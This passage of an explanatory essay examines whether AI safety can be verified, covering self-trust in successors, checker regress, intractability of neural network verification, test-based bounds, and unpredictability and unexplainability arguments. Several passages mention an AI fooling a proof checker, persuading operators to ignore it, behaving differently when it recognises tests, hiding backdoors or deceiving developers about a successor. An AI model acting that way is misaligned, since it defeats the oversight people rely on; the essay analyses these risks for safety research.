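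The obstacle limits only what the AI itself can prove about its successors. People who already trust T can add an axiom stating that any action T proves safe is safe. They can then prove that every successor will take only safe actions, provided that each one still acts only on proofs from T. *Paradoxes of rational agency* similarly suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A developer could keep the axioms and the proof checker fixed and let the AI improve everything else, including its methods for finding proofs. The AI could then never adopt stronger axioms on its own, and it would have to forgo any safe action that T could not prove safe.

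### Partial ways around the obstacle

An AI can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. ZF set theory cannot prove that its own safety proofs are correct, but adding their correctness as an axiom gives a stronger system that can approve a successor using plain ZF. Repeating this step ten times gives a system that can approve ten generations of successors, each able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue such a chain forever without letting the axioms fall below a chosen strength. But some attempts to let agents trust their successors more freely lead to errors. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent whose important task is to press a button once, on any day it chooses. Each day's version proves that some later version will press the button, so it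 waits, and no version ever presses it.

More limited approaches avoid this error. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain agents can approve similar successors in environments where they can prove some helpful basic facts. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tried to implement another workaround in HOL, a system for writing and checking formal proofs. According to MIRI's *New paper*, they ran into difficulties that the earlier theory had not revealed.

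Another option is to change the logic. Löb's theorem depends on three assumptions about a reasoner: it believes whatever its logic proves, it believes the consequences of its beliefs, and it believes that it has the beliefs it has. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once a reasoner can form statements about its own beliefs, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem. Developers would still need to show that an AI using either logic was safe.

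A system that reasons with probabilities can have a different kind of self-trust. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs longer. Suppose it currently gives a statement a low probability. Roughly speaking, if it assumes that its future self will be more than 95% confident in the statement, its own probability rises to at least 95%. It therefore trusts its future beliefs without having to prove that they will be correct.

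The algorithm's trust in its future self has to be slightly imprecise. Consider the sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the algorithm knows that the future probability will be exactly 50%, it knows the sentence is false, so it should not defer to its future self. If it knows only that the future probability will be extremely close to 50%, it can reasonably answer about 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a form of self-trust in which current beliefs refer to future ones only with limited precision. The guarantee holds only in the long run, with no fixed date by which the algorithm's judgements become reliable. It concerns the accuracy of beliefs, so an AI with harmful goals could trust itself in the same way.

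Work on tiling has since turned to agents that choose actions by their expected value. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. They show that an agent which chooses its responses to all possible situations at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later one.

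They also consider a more realistic agent, which decides how to respond to each situation separately. For this agent, they have to assume that its separate decisions will fit together well, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then look for weaker assumptions, and present all their results as sketches. Even a finished theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps its goals. People would still have to establish that the goals were good.

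### Is self-trust needed at all?

In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the problem deserves special attention. People have no axiom stating that their own reasoning is correct, and they trust themselves, as far as they do, because of their record. Christiano thinks an AI could treat its successor's judgements like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that further evidence could overturn.

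Christiano also argues that the number of risky changes may be small. Ten successive improvements of 30% make a system more than 13 times as productive, so developers could combine many small changes into tens of large ones and examine each carefully. Earlier versions could watch their successors at work. Christiano worries most about faults that conceal themselves, but thinks they are much less likely than ordinary faults.

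The number of changes does make a large difference. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault that nobody noticed, a system would have a 99% chance of getting through ten changes without one, but only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand. Developers would have to estimate the real chance, though, and faults that conceal themselves would make it hard to measure. Christiano's argument also assumes that the first version of the AI shares our values and reasons as well as we do. If developers cannot verify that, its approval of the second version is weak evidence that the second version is safe.

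### Who checks the checker?

Every arrangement so far relies on a checker that could be faulty, as could any second checker used to check the first. Yampolskiy calls this the infinite regress of verifiers, and notes that the chain typically ends with a human whose own reasoning nobody can verify. Human checkers also miss errors, and Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain them. Having a program verify itself does not solve the problem, because a fault could make it wrongly approve its own code.

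Gumbau Mezquita extends the regress to AI systems that supervise one another, arguing that a supervisor weaker than the AI it oversees can examine only part of that AI's behaviour. A supervisor that could examine all of it would have to be a general, self-modifying AI too, and would need its own supervisor. The supervisor at the top would therefore always be uncertified, however many levels people added.

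But a checker doesn't have to be as capable as the AI whose work it checks. A proof checker only tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. How the proof was found doesn't matter, so the same short program can check the work of a student or a superintelligence. The checker also doesn't need to rewrite itself, so Gumbau Mezquita's argument about self-modifying supervisors does not apply to it.

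A small, fixed checker therefore makes the regress much less troubling, because many people can read its code and write other checkers to compare it with. If two checkers each had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their faults were independent, the chance that both accepted it would be one in a million. Yampolskiy is right that this never reaches certainty, but the checker does not become less reliable just because a more intelligent AI found the proof.

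A proof checker could become less reliable if the AI submitting proofs were trying to get a false one accepted, because a superintelligence might search for bugs that honest provers run into only by accident. Keeping the checker's code secret would offer limited protection, since Moser and colleagues point out that an AI could learn about a hidden gate from which changes the gate accepts and rejects. Independent checkers help only if they do not share the bug. Even a correct checker offers no protection if the AI can replace it or persuade its operators to ignore it.

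The checker also cannot verify that a specification still means what people intended after the AI changes its model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a goal stated in terms of atoms. Finding the atoms is relatively easy in a model built from atoms, but much harder in one based on quantum physics. If a later version of the AI adopts the quantum model, somebody has to decide what the old requirement means in the new terms, and the checker can confirm only that the AI meets the requirement as translated.

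## Is verification possible in principle but too expensive?

Undecidability requires unlimited memory. A program that runs on a real computer and takes no outside input must eventually stop or repeat itself, so a checker can find out whether the program ever opens the safe by running a sealed-off copy for long enough. If the program has n bits of memory, including the bits that record which instruction comes next, it has 2ⁿ possible states, so the checker can stop after 2ⁿ steps.

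It may take a very long time, though. With 20 bits of memory, 2ⁿ is about a million steps, which a computer can run in a moment. With 300 bits, too few to store 40 letters, it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which *The Alignment Trap* puts at about 10⁸⁰. Faster computers hardly help. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more bit.

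Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. Working backwards from the final positions would reveal the best move in every earlier one. But a computer that examined 10¹⁸ positions a second would need over 200 million times the age of the universe to go through them all.

### P, NP, coNP and PSPACE

Checking every state is only one method, and another might be much faster. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The yes-or-no problems that have efficient algorithms form the class P.

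NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check efficiently. One example is deciding whether the variables in a formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)" can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Any set of values that works is a certificate that the answer is "yes".

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. One example is deciding whether a formula is true for every choice of values, since a single choice that makes it false proves that the answer is "no". Safety questions often have this form, because one harmful response proves that an AI is unsafe.

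PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The checker that counts to 2ⁿ stays within this memory limit because it needs only n bits for the copy and about n more for the counter. PSPACE contains NP and coNP, since a computer can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory.

The hardest problems in a class are "complete" for it, which means an efficient algorithm for one of them would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in the class. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any problem complete for NP, coNP or PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

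Gumbau Mezquita argues that describing the behaviour of a self-improving AI requires a logical language in which some questions are as hard as anything in PSPACE. If P and PSPACE differ, no efficient checker can answer all of these questions, even for one fixed, finite environment. Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no method can take less than exponential time, but this does not follow from the assumption that P and PSPACE differ. A method could be too slow to count as efficient and still be much faster than 2ⁿ. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem does not imply that every specification in the language is hard to check.

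### What neural network verifiers can do

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether any allowed input to a ReLU network leads to a forbidden output. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network:

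1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For each clause, such as "A or B or C", the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)). The result is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For "not A", the network uses 1 − a in place of a.
3. The network adds up the results for all k clauses. The total is k only if every clause is true.

If k is the forbidden output, the network can produce it if and only if some choice of values makes the formula true. (Extra units handle inputs between 0 and 1.) An efficient method for finding forbidden outputs in all ReLU networks would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently. Proving that a network has no forbidden outputs is the opposite question, so it is coNP-complete.

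ReLUs make verification difficult. Each one either passes its total on or outputs 0, and once we know which of these every ReLU does, the rest of the problem is easy. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier that splits a problem into cases only when it can't make progress otherwise, and tested it on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks were part of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

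The verifier took under eight hours in total to prove that 42 of these networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It took more than four days to prove a requirement about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. Even so, the 41 proofs needed only about 1.5 million case splits in total, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰.

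Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, answered all 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds each. The table shows its results on some of the competition's networks. Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts.

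| Networks | Parameters | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The scores do not fall steadily with network size, partly because the questions differed. For VGGNet16, some questions allowed a change to only one pixel. For the other image networks, the people who set the questions had removed many of the easy ones.

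Most of the questions about images were about whether a network would keep giving the right label if a particular picture changed slightly. A proof of this covers infinitely many versions of the picture, but all of them closely resemble the original. Some questions about control systems covered every state within a bounded range. α,β-CROWN answered all 12 of these, but the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

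Some verifiers gave wrong answers. One set of 50 questions used networks with known violations that ordinary search methods have trouble finding. α,β-CROWN found a violation in all 50 cases, but two other programs wrongly reported that the requirement held, one in 12 cases and the other in 18.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call neural network verification "an open problem" in their competition report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network in the 2026 competition had only 138 million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. A verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second. Progress on verifiers may therefore speed up as AI improves, but the systems that need verifying will improve too.

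### Hard cases and typical cases

Even if a verification problem is NP-complete or coNP-complete, many cases may be easy, though some are probably very hard. The 2025 competition included 100 networks that encoded random logical formulas, using a construction similar to the one in Katz and colleagues' proof. The formulas had up to 100 variables, or about 10³⁰ possible combinations of values. Three verifiers gave the correct answer for all 100 networks, but larger or specially chosen formulas could still be too hard for them.

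How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is built. Kaulen and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it behaves identically but is harder to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the verification problems in a set that included such networks. Two AIs could therefore behave identically while only one was feasible to verify, so we could not tell how hard a superintelligence would be to verify from its capabilities alone.

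It is unclear how far the good results on small networks will carry over. A verifier does well when it can rule out many combinations at once, and nobody knows whether the networks inside a superintelligence would allow this. Training usually rewards performance rather than ease of verification, so typical powerful systems could be hard to verify even if no theorem requires them to be.

### The theorems in *The Alignment Trap*

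*The Alignment Trap* argues that verification will become intractable just as AI becomes powerful enough to need it. Its main theorem on verification uses a formula with m variables and a hypothetical AI that receives values for them. The AI acts safely if the values make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false. It is therefore perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every choice of values, and determining that is coNP-complete.

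The paper makes four assumptions:

- The AI is highly expressive, meaning that it can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers to m chosen inputs.
- Verification must cover every possible input.
- A higher error rate never means a lower risk.
- Society tolerates less risk as AI becomes more powerful.

This theorem depends only on the assumptions about expressiveness and about covering every input. Its proof needs more expressiveness than the paper assumes, because a formula with m variables has 2ᵐ possible inputs, not m. Katz and colleagues' construction fills this gap, since a ReLU network of moderate size can compute any such formula.

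Another theorem in *The Alignment Trap* extends the result to verifiers that tolerate some errors. If the formula is false for even one choice of values, the AI fails on at least one input in 2ᵐ. So if the tolerated error rate is below 1/2ᵐ, an AI within the limit must make no errors, and the problem is as hard as before.

That condition greatly weakens the conclusion. *The Alignment Trap* says that high-impact AI needs an error rate of at most one in a billion, and that verifying this is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, so at that error rate the proof covers only formulas with fewer than 30 variables. Such a formula has at most about 540 million combinations of values, all of which an ordinary computer can try. For a formula with 100 variables, the proof applies only to error rates below about one in 10³⁰. Even if society tolerates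 less and less risk, the acceptable error rate would have to fall that low before the theorem mattered.

At higher error rates, random tests can distinguish an AI that never fails from one that fails more often than the limit allows. It may still be hard to tell whether a borderline AI is above or below the limit, but developers can avoid this problem by leaving a margin.

*The Alignment Trap* also claims that, under some general conditions, any impossibility result for perfect safety carries over to every positive error rate. The proof relies on the false premise that every system within a loose error limit is also within a stricter one. For example, a system that fails once in a thousand times does not meet a limit of once in a million.

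The paper's defence of worst-case analysis is stronger. Computer scientists often accept an algorithm that is slow in rare cases if it is usually fast. *The Alignment Trap* argues that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. Such an AI could cause a disaster even if its error rate on random inputs were tiny.

This is a good reason to demand safety on every input, but it does not show that the AI will be one of the hardest systems to verify. For example, a program that only counts through even numbers is safe on every input, and the proof is short. The coNP result would prevent verification only if the AI that developers want to use is itself a hard case.

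Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the maker of an AI system can hide a flaw that is detectable in principle but would take too much computation to find. This result applies to flaws that someone has hidden deliberately, so it matters most to people who receive an AI from a source they do not trust. It could also matter to developers who let an AI design its successor, if that AI tried to deceive them. Accidental flaws can also escape detection, but the cryptographic result does not imply that they will.

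### How many tests would be enough?

If a proof is too expensive, developers can rely on a large number of tests. Suppose an AI has the same probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this equal to 0.05:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
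3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a system's true failure rate were higher than 3/n, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure. Three thousand failure-free trials therefore put an upper bound of about one in a thousand on the failure rate, and lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials.

According to Katz and colleagues, earlier certification of the collision-avoidance system included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none of these tests had revealed a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been two per million encounters. Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient because it cannot prove that a network has no faults between the inputs tested.

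An AI that acts frequently needs a much lower failure rate per decision. *The Alignment Trap* describes one that makes a thousand decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions, or once every 11.6 days. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI working at that speed would fail less than once a century, on average, would take about 9.5 trillion decisions without a failure, which is three centuries' worth. A thousand copies running in parallel could make that many in under four months. More computers can therefore supply enough trials, provided that the trials can run in simulation and somebody can recognise a failure.

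More computers do not make the trials representative. The 3/n bound holds only while the mix of situations stays the same, as with the self-driving car's record. Suppose one trial in a million involves an attempt to seize control of a power grid. Three million trials would include about three such attempts. If the AI behaved well in all three, its failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 63% at the same level of confidence. If the situation later became common, the bound of one in a million would no longer apply. The bound also fails if the AI can recognise tests and behaves differently during them.

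### Is intractability a permanent limit?

It will never be possible to check every state of a large computer one by one, since even 300 bits have more states than the universe has atoms. This limit holds in principle, but only for that method, and the proofs about ACAS Xu show that other methods can avoid it.

If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, an efficient verifier that gives the right answer for every neural network is also impossible in principle. Better computers would not change this, and a superintelligence could not write such a verifier either. If NP and coNP differ as well, some safe networks have no short proof of safety. Neither inequality has been proved, so this limit is conditional, unlike undecidability.

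For a particular AI that developers choose, intractability is not a permanent limit as far as anyone knows, because it depends on the AI's design, the requirement and the available methods, all of which can change. Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks that took hours or days in 2017 took less than two minutes each in 2025. But those networks have 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, and no one has yet verified a broad safety requirement for a large language model.

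## Can a system be known to be safe if its actions cannot be predicted?

Some researchers argue that people can never predict what a more intelligent agent will do, and so can never guarantee that it is safe. The idea goes back to Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than our own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of how the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else".

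Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that science fiction authors were running into "an opaque wall across the future". He thought people would have to discard their models of the world once superhuman intelligence arrived. But he also thought people could influence what happened afterwards by choosing the initial conditions.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the idea into a proof. The claim is that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a superintelligence will take to achieve its goals, even if they know what the goals are. The proof is by contradiction:

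1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

This rules out predicting every decision, but people may still be able to predict many. If a chess player has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it, however strong the player is. Some tasks are also too simple for anyone to be superhuman at them, so a superintelligence could not beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, for example.

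For harder tasks, the core of the argument is correct. If an AI outperforms everyone at a task, nobody working alone can predict all its decisions in time, because anyone who could would do equally well by copying them. But a person might still predict most of its decisions, such as 39 of its 40 moves in a chess game, and miss only the winning move.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as a system must be equally intelligent. If a chess program displayed each of its moves an hour before playing it, a beginner could predict and copy every move but would be no better at finding good ones. Someone can predict a decision without being able to come up with it if the information can come from somewhere else.

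Developers can find out what an AI will do by running a copy of it. If the AI makes no random choices and the copy receives the same inputs, the copy will make the same decisions. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that a person could even work through the code of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov, with pencil and paper. At one position per second, a move that required examining 100 million positions would take more than three years.

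The page says only that programmers can't predict the moves of a superhuman chess program "without machine aid". Yampolskiy's proof needs the same qualification. If a person with a copy of a superintelligence counts as equally capable, the proof still holds, but it doesn't limit developers, who would have the copy. Their difficulty is instead that a copy shows them only what the AI does with the inputs they think of giving it.

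Yampolskiy also accepts that people can make statistical predictions that are better than chance. For example, *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes a chess model that gives each legal move a probability, based partly on how highly strong chess programs rate the move.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess players have ratings that rise when they do better than expected and fall when they do worse. Under the Elo formula, a player who is D points stronger than an opponent should score, on average,

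1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw ½. If D is 0, this is 0.5. If D is 800, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. FIDE, the international chess federation, describes the formula in *Some comments on the Rating system* as a close approximation to the tables it uses. The table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) rounds the expected score up to 1 for any gap above 735 points.

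Somebody who barely knows the rules of chess can predict the winner of a game from the two players' ratings, without being able to predict the moves. As a program gets better at chess, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this combination "Vingean uncertainty".

Arbital shows that our knowledge of who will win a chess game does not come from predicting individual moves. Suppose you give a probability to each move Deep Blue might make in any position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. You would make the same prediction about either program's next move, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely would probably be a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the program had probably found something you missed.

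The prediction that the stronger player will win holds only under normal conditions. Leela Chess Zero (2026), the project behind a superhuman chess engine, offered $300 to the first person to win at least ten games against the engine, and more than they lost, when it started without both knights. The project thought this would probably take one of the world's best players. Nobody could have worked out from ratings based on ordinary games how strong a player it would take.

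### What the observer must know about the agent's goals

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To predict this, you must know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get you there.

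If the driver were a kidnapper, the same skill and local knowledge would make you confident of ending up somewhere else, though the first few turns might be the same as on an honest trip. The chess prediction also depends on what the players want. A player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 0.99 points per game if both want to win. If somebody has bribed the stronger player to lose, the expected score is close to 0, and you may not be able to tell from earlier games.

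Greater capability is therefore reassuring only if the AI has the right goal. Suppose developers are 99% sure that an AI will achieve its goal, but only 70% sure that the goal is the one they intended. They should then be about 69% sure that it will achieve what they intended. Making the AI more capable could raise this figure by at most one percentage point, and would make the AI more dangerous if its goal were wrong.

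One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the airport example to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather, but we can predict the room's temperature from the thermostat's design. We also know from Kasparov's record that he will beat an ordinary chess master. Evidence about an AI's goals could also come from its design or its past behaviour.

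Past behaviour has limits as evidence, even when observers know the goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and aims to make patients well. Its developers want to use it for new patients, who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the developers have observed, but they differ about the new patients:

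| Patients | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Observed so far, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will give the new patients B if it has learned one model and A if it has learned the other, and its behaviour so far does not show which.

But safety may not require an exact prediction. Bellot and colleagues call an AI "weakly predictable" in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one decision. That is enough for safety if they can rule out every dangerous decision. They can rule out a decision if some alternative is better for the AI's goal under every model that fits the observations. Watching the AI in more environments can help, because fewer models will fit.

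But the AI may have a different goal from the one that observers see it achieving. Bellot and colleagues show that if observers assume nothing about how the two goals are related, they can infer nothing about the AI's decisions in new situations. If they assume that the goals usually agree, they can infer something, but less than if they knew the AI's goal exactly. These results concern evidence from behaviour alone, so they don't rule out learning more by examining how the AI works.

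We can predict some of an AI's behavior without knowing its final goal, but these predictions are not reassuring. Arbital gives the example of finding an alien machine that efficiently collects and distributes energy. We could tell that something intelligent had designed it without knowing what the energy was for, because energy is useful for almost any purpose. Yampolskiy expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to pursue intermediate goals like gathering energy. So we might be able to predict that a superintelligence would gather resources without knowing whether it would leave any for us.

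### Guaranteeing safety without knowing the goal

Suppose a superintelligence chooses any whole number, a simple program doubles it and prints the result, and printing 7 is the only unsafe outcome. Nobody can predict what the program will print, but we know it will never print 7, whatever the superintelligence wants, because doubling a whole number always gives an even number.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", although people can still make AI safer. The doubling program shows that unpredictability alone does not justify this conclusion. It also requires that some of the unpredictable actions could be harmful, and that nobody could rule out the harmful ones without predicting each action.

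Real systems can have similar guarantees. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over, because it can only choose moves.

This kind of guarantee is much harder to get for an AI that talks to people, since any of its sentences might do harm. According to Arbital, which Yampolskiy quotes, a superintelligence might find strategies that we would not understand even if we saw them in advance. Arbital considers human psychology a likely place for such strategies because it is complicated and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it.

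Tighter restrictions would also make the AI less useful. According to The Decoder, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram warns that an AI under too many restrictions will produce little that is new, while an unrestricted one will do things that people neither predicted nor wanted.

### Computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem alongside a different explanation of why some behaviour is unpredictable, Wolfram's computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to finding out what it will do. As Wolfram says in Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), "you have to explicitly run the rules". Even very simple processes can be irreducible, so the process doesn't have to be more intelligent than the observer.

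Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30. It starts with a row of white squares that contains one black square, and then adds rows underneath. A new square is black if exactly one of these statements is true:

- The square above and to the left is black.
- The square directly above is black, or the one above and to the right is, or both are.

With 1 for black and 0 for white, the pattern begins:

```
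      1
    1 1 1
  1 1 0 0 1
1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the middle column of Rule 30 passes standard tests of randomness. This does not prove that there is no shortcut for computing it. In 2019, Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for three unsolved problems about Rule 30. One, Silicon UK reported, was whether finding the nth square of the middle column always takes an amount of work at least proportional to n.

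Even if there is no shortcut to the middle column, we can predict other parts of the pattern without running the rule. For example, we know the pattern's left edge is black in the millionth row, because the rule makes a square black when the squares directly above it and above to its left are white and the one above to its right is black, as they always are at the left edge. We also know how wide the pattern will be in any row, because it grows by exactly one square on each side per row.

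Prediction can also be possible on a larger scale. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who built simpler processes that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible ones without the small details. Similarly, an AI could have a provable safety property even if there were no shortcut to predicting its individual actions. However, the property people care about may not be one of the predictable ones.

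Even if an AI's computation is irreducible, developers could predict its actions by running a copy, perhaps on a faster computer. But they would also have to predict the inputs that the AI will receive from the world, which is sometimes impossible because small uncertainties grow quickly. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks. No amount of intelligence would let anyone predict the path much further, though even someone who has never studied physics can predict that the ball will end up at the bottom.

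### Which part is permanent

If an AI outperforms every unaided person at a task, no unaided person can foresee all its decisions in that task. Better science cannot remove this limit, because anyone who could foresee all the decisions could do the task as well as the AI. Similarly, if a computation has no shortcut, neither we nor a superintelligence will ever be able to predict its result without running it.

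Neither limit prevents people from knowing an AI's goals. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves. Developers of today's leading AI systems mostly shape goals through training, so they have to find out afterwards what a system has learned to aim for. The argument from unpredictability does not settle whether they can do this reliably for a superintelligence.

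## Can a system be known to be safe if it cannot be explained to us?

Developers who don't know what an AI has learned to aim for could look for an explanation of its decisions, either by asking the AI or by examining how it works. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this can never fully succeed for a superintelligence, and makes two claims:

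- Unexplainability: for some of its decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and understandable.
- Incomprehensibility: for some of its decisions, no person could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

Unexplainability and incomprehensibility are almost the same claim if "understandable" means understandable to people, but Yampolskiy supports unexplainability mostly with mathematics and incomprehensibility mostly with observations about people.

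### Accurate or simple

Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that decides mortgage applications using 100 facts about each applicant. A complete explanation of a decision would list all 100 facts and every weight in the network, which would amount to a copy of the model and be no use to the applicant. The AI could instead name just the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

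To show that the problem is unavoidable, Yampolskiy compares an explanation to a compressed file from which a computer can recover the original exactly. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. For example, there are eight three-bit strings but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model it explains must predict the wrong output for at least one input. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input. If a simpler explanation predicted every output correctly, it would itself be such a program and would be shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

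Both proofs are valid, but they are about perfect reproduction. The counting argument shows that some strings cannot be shortened, but it doesn't show that a trained network is one of them. A network with a billion weights might only determine whether a number is even, and a one-line explanation would be completely accurate. A superintelligence would be far more complex, though, so a short and complete account of what it does is probably impossible.

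A single decision can be easier to explain than the whole system. Rao shows that an explanation covering only inputs close to a given input never needs to be more complex than an equally accurate explanation covering all inputs. Suppose the mortgage AI adds up points and approves anyone with at least 50. An applicant gets 60 points from two facts, and the other 98 facts can change the total by at most 8. The two facts guarantee approval, so an explanation that mentions only them is short and exactly right. If the other facts could take away 20 points, the explanation would be incomplete, because the total could fall below 50.

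Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem. If each decision corresponds to a mathematical conjecture and each explanation to a proof, some decisions have no explanation, because some true conjectures have no proof. Yampolskiy admits that this translation does not preserve the meaning of the decisions. The translation also sets a high standard, because the ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Safety does not require such a proof, because a chess move can be harmless even if nobody can prove that it was the best one.

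### Explaining only one property

People may need to explain only one thing about an AI to verify that it is safe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a small example in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, using a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. ARC chose the logical operations in the top half of the circuit at random, and built the bottom half so that it always gives the opposite answer. The circuit outputs "true" if either half does.

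The circuit's two halves always give opposite answers, so one of them is always true and the circuit always outputs "true". We can know this without knowing what the top half computes. Testing all combinations of the circuit's eight inputs would take 256 trials, but the explanation depends on only 23 yes-or-no facts about how the two halves match. For a circuit of the same design with 64 inputs, the explanation would need 191 such facts, while exhaustive testing would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ trials.

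As with the Riemann proof, people could rely on a proof that an AI meets a safety specification without following the proof, as long as they understood the specification.

Therefore, even if nobody can fully explain an AI, someone may still be able to verify that it is safe. Yampolskiy's arguments would count against this only if every proof of safety had to include a full explanation of the AI.

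### The detail that was left out

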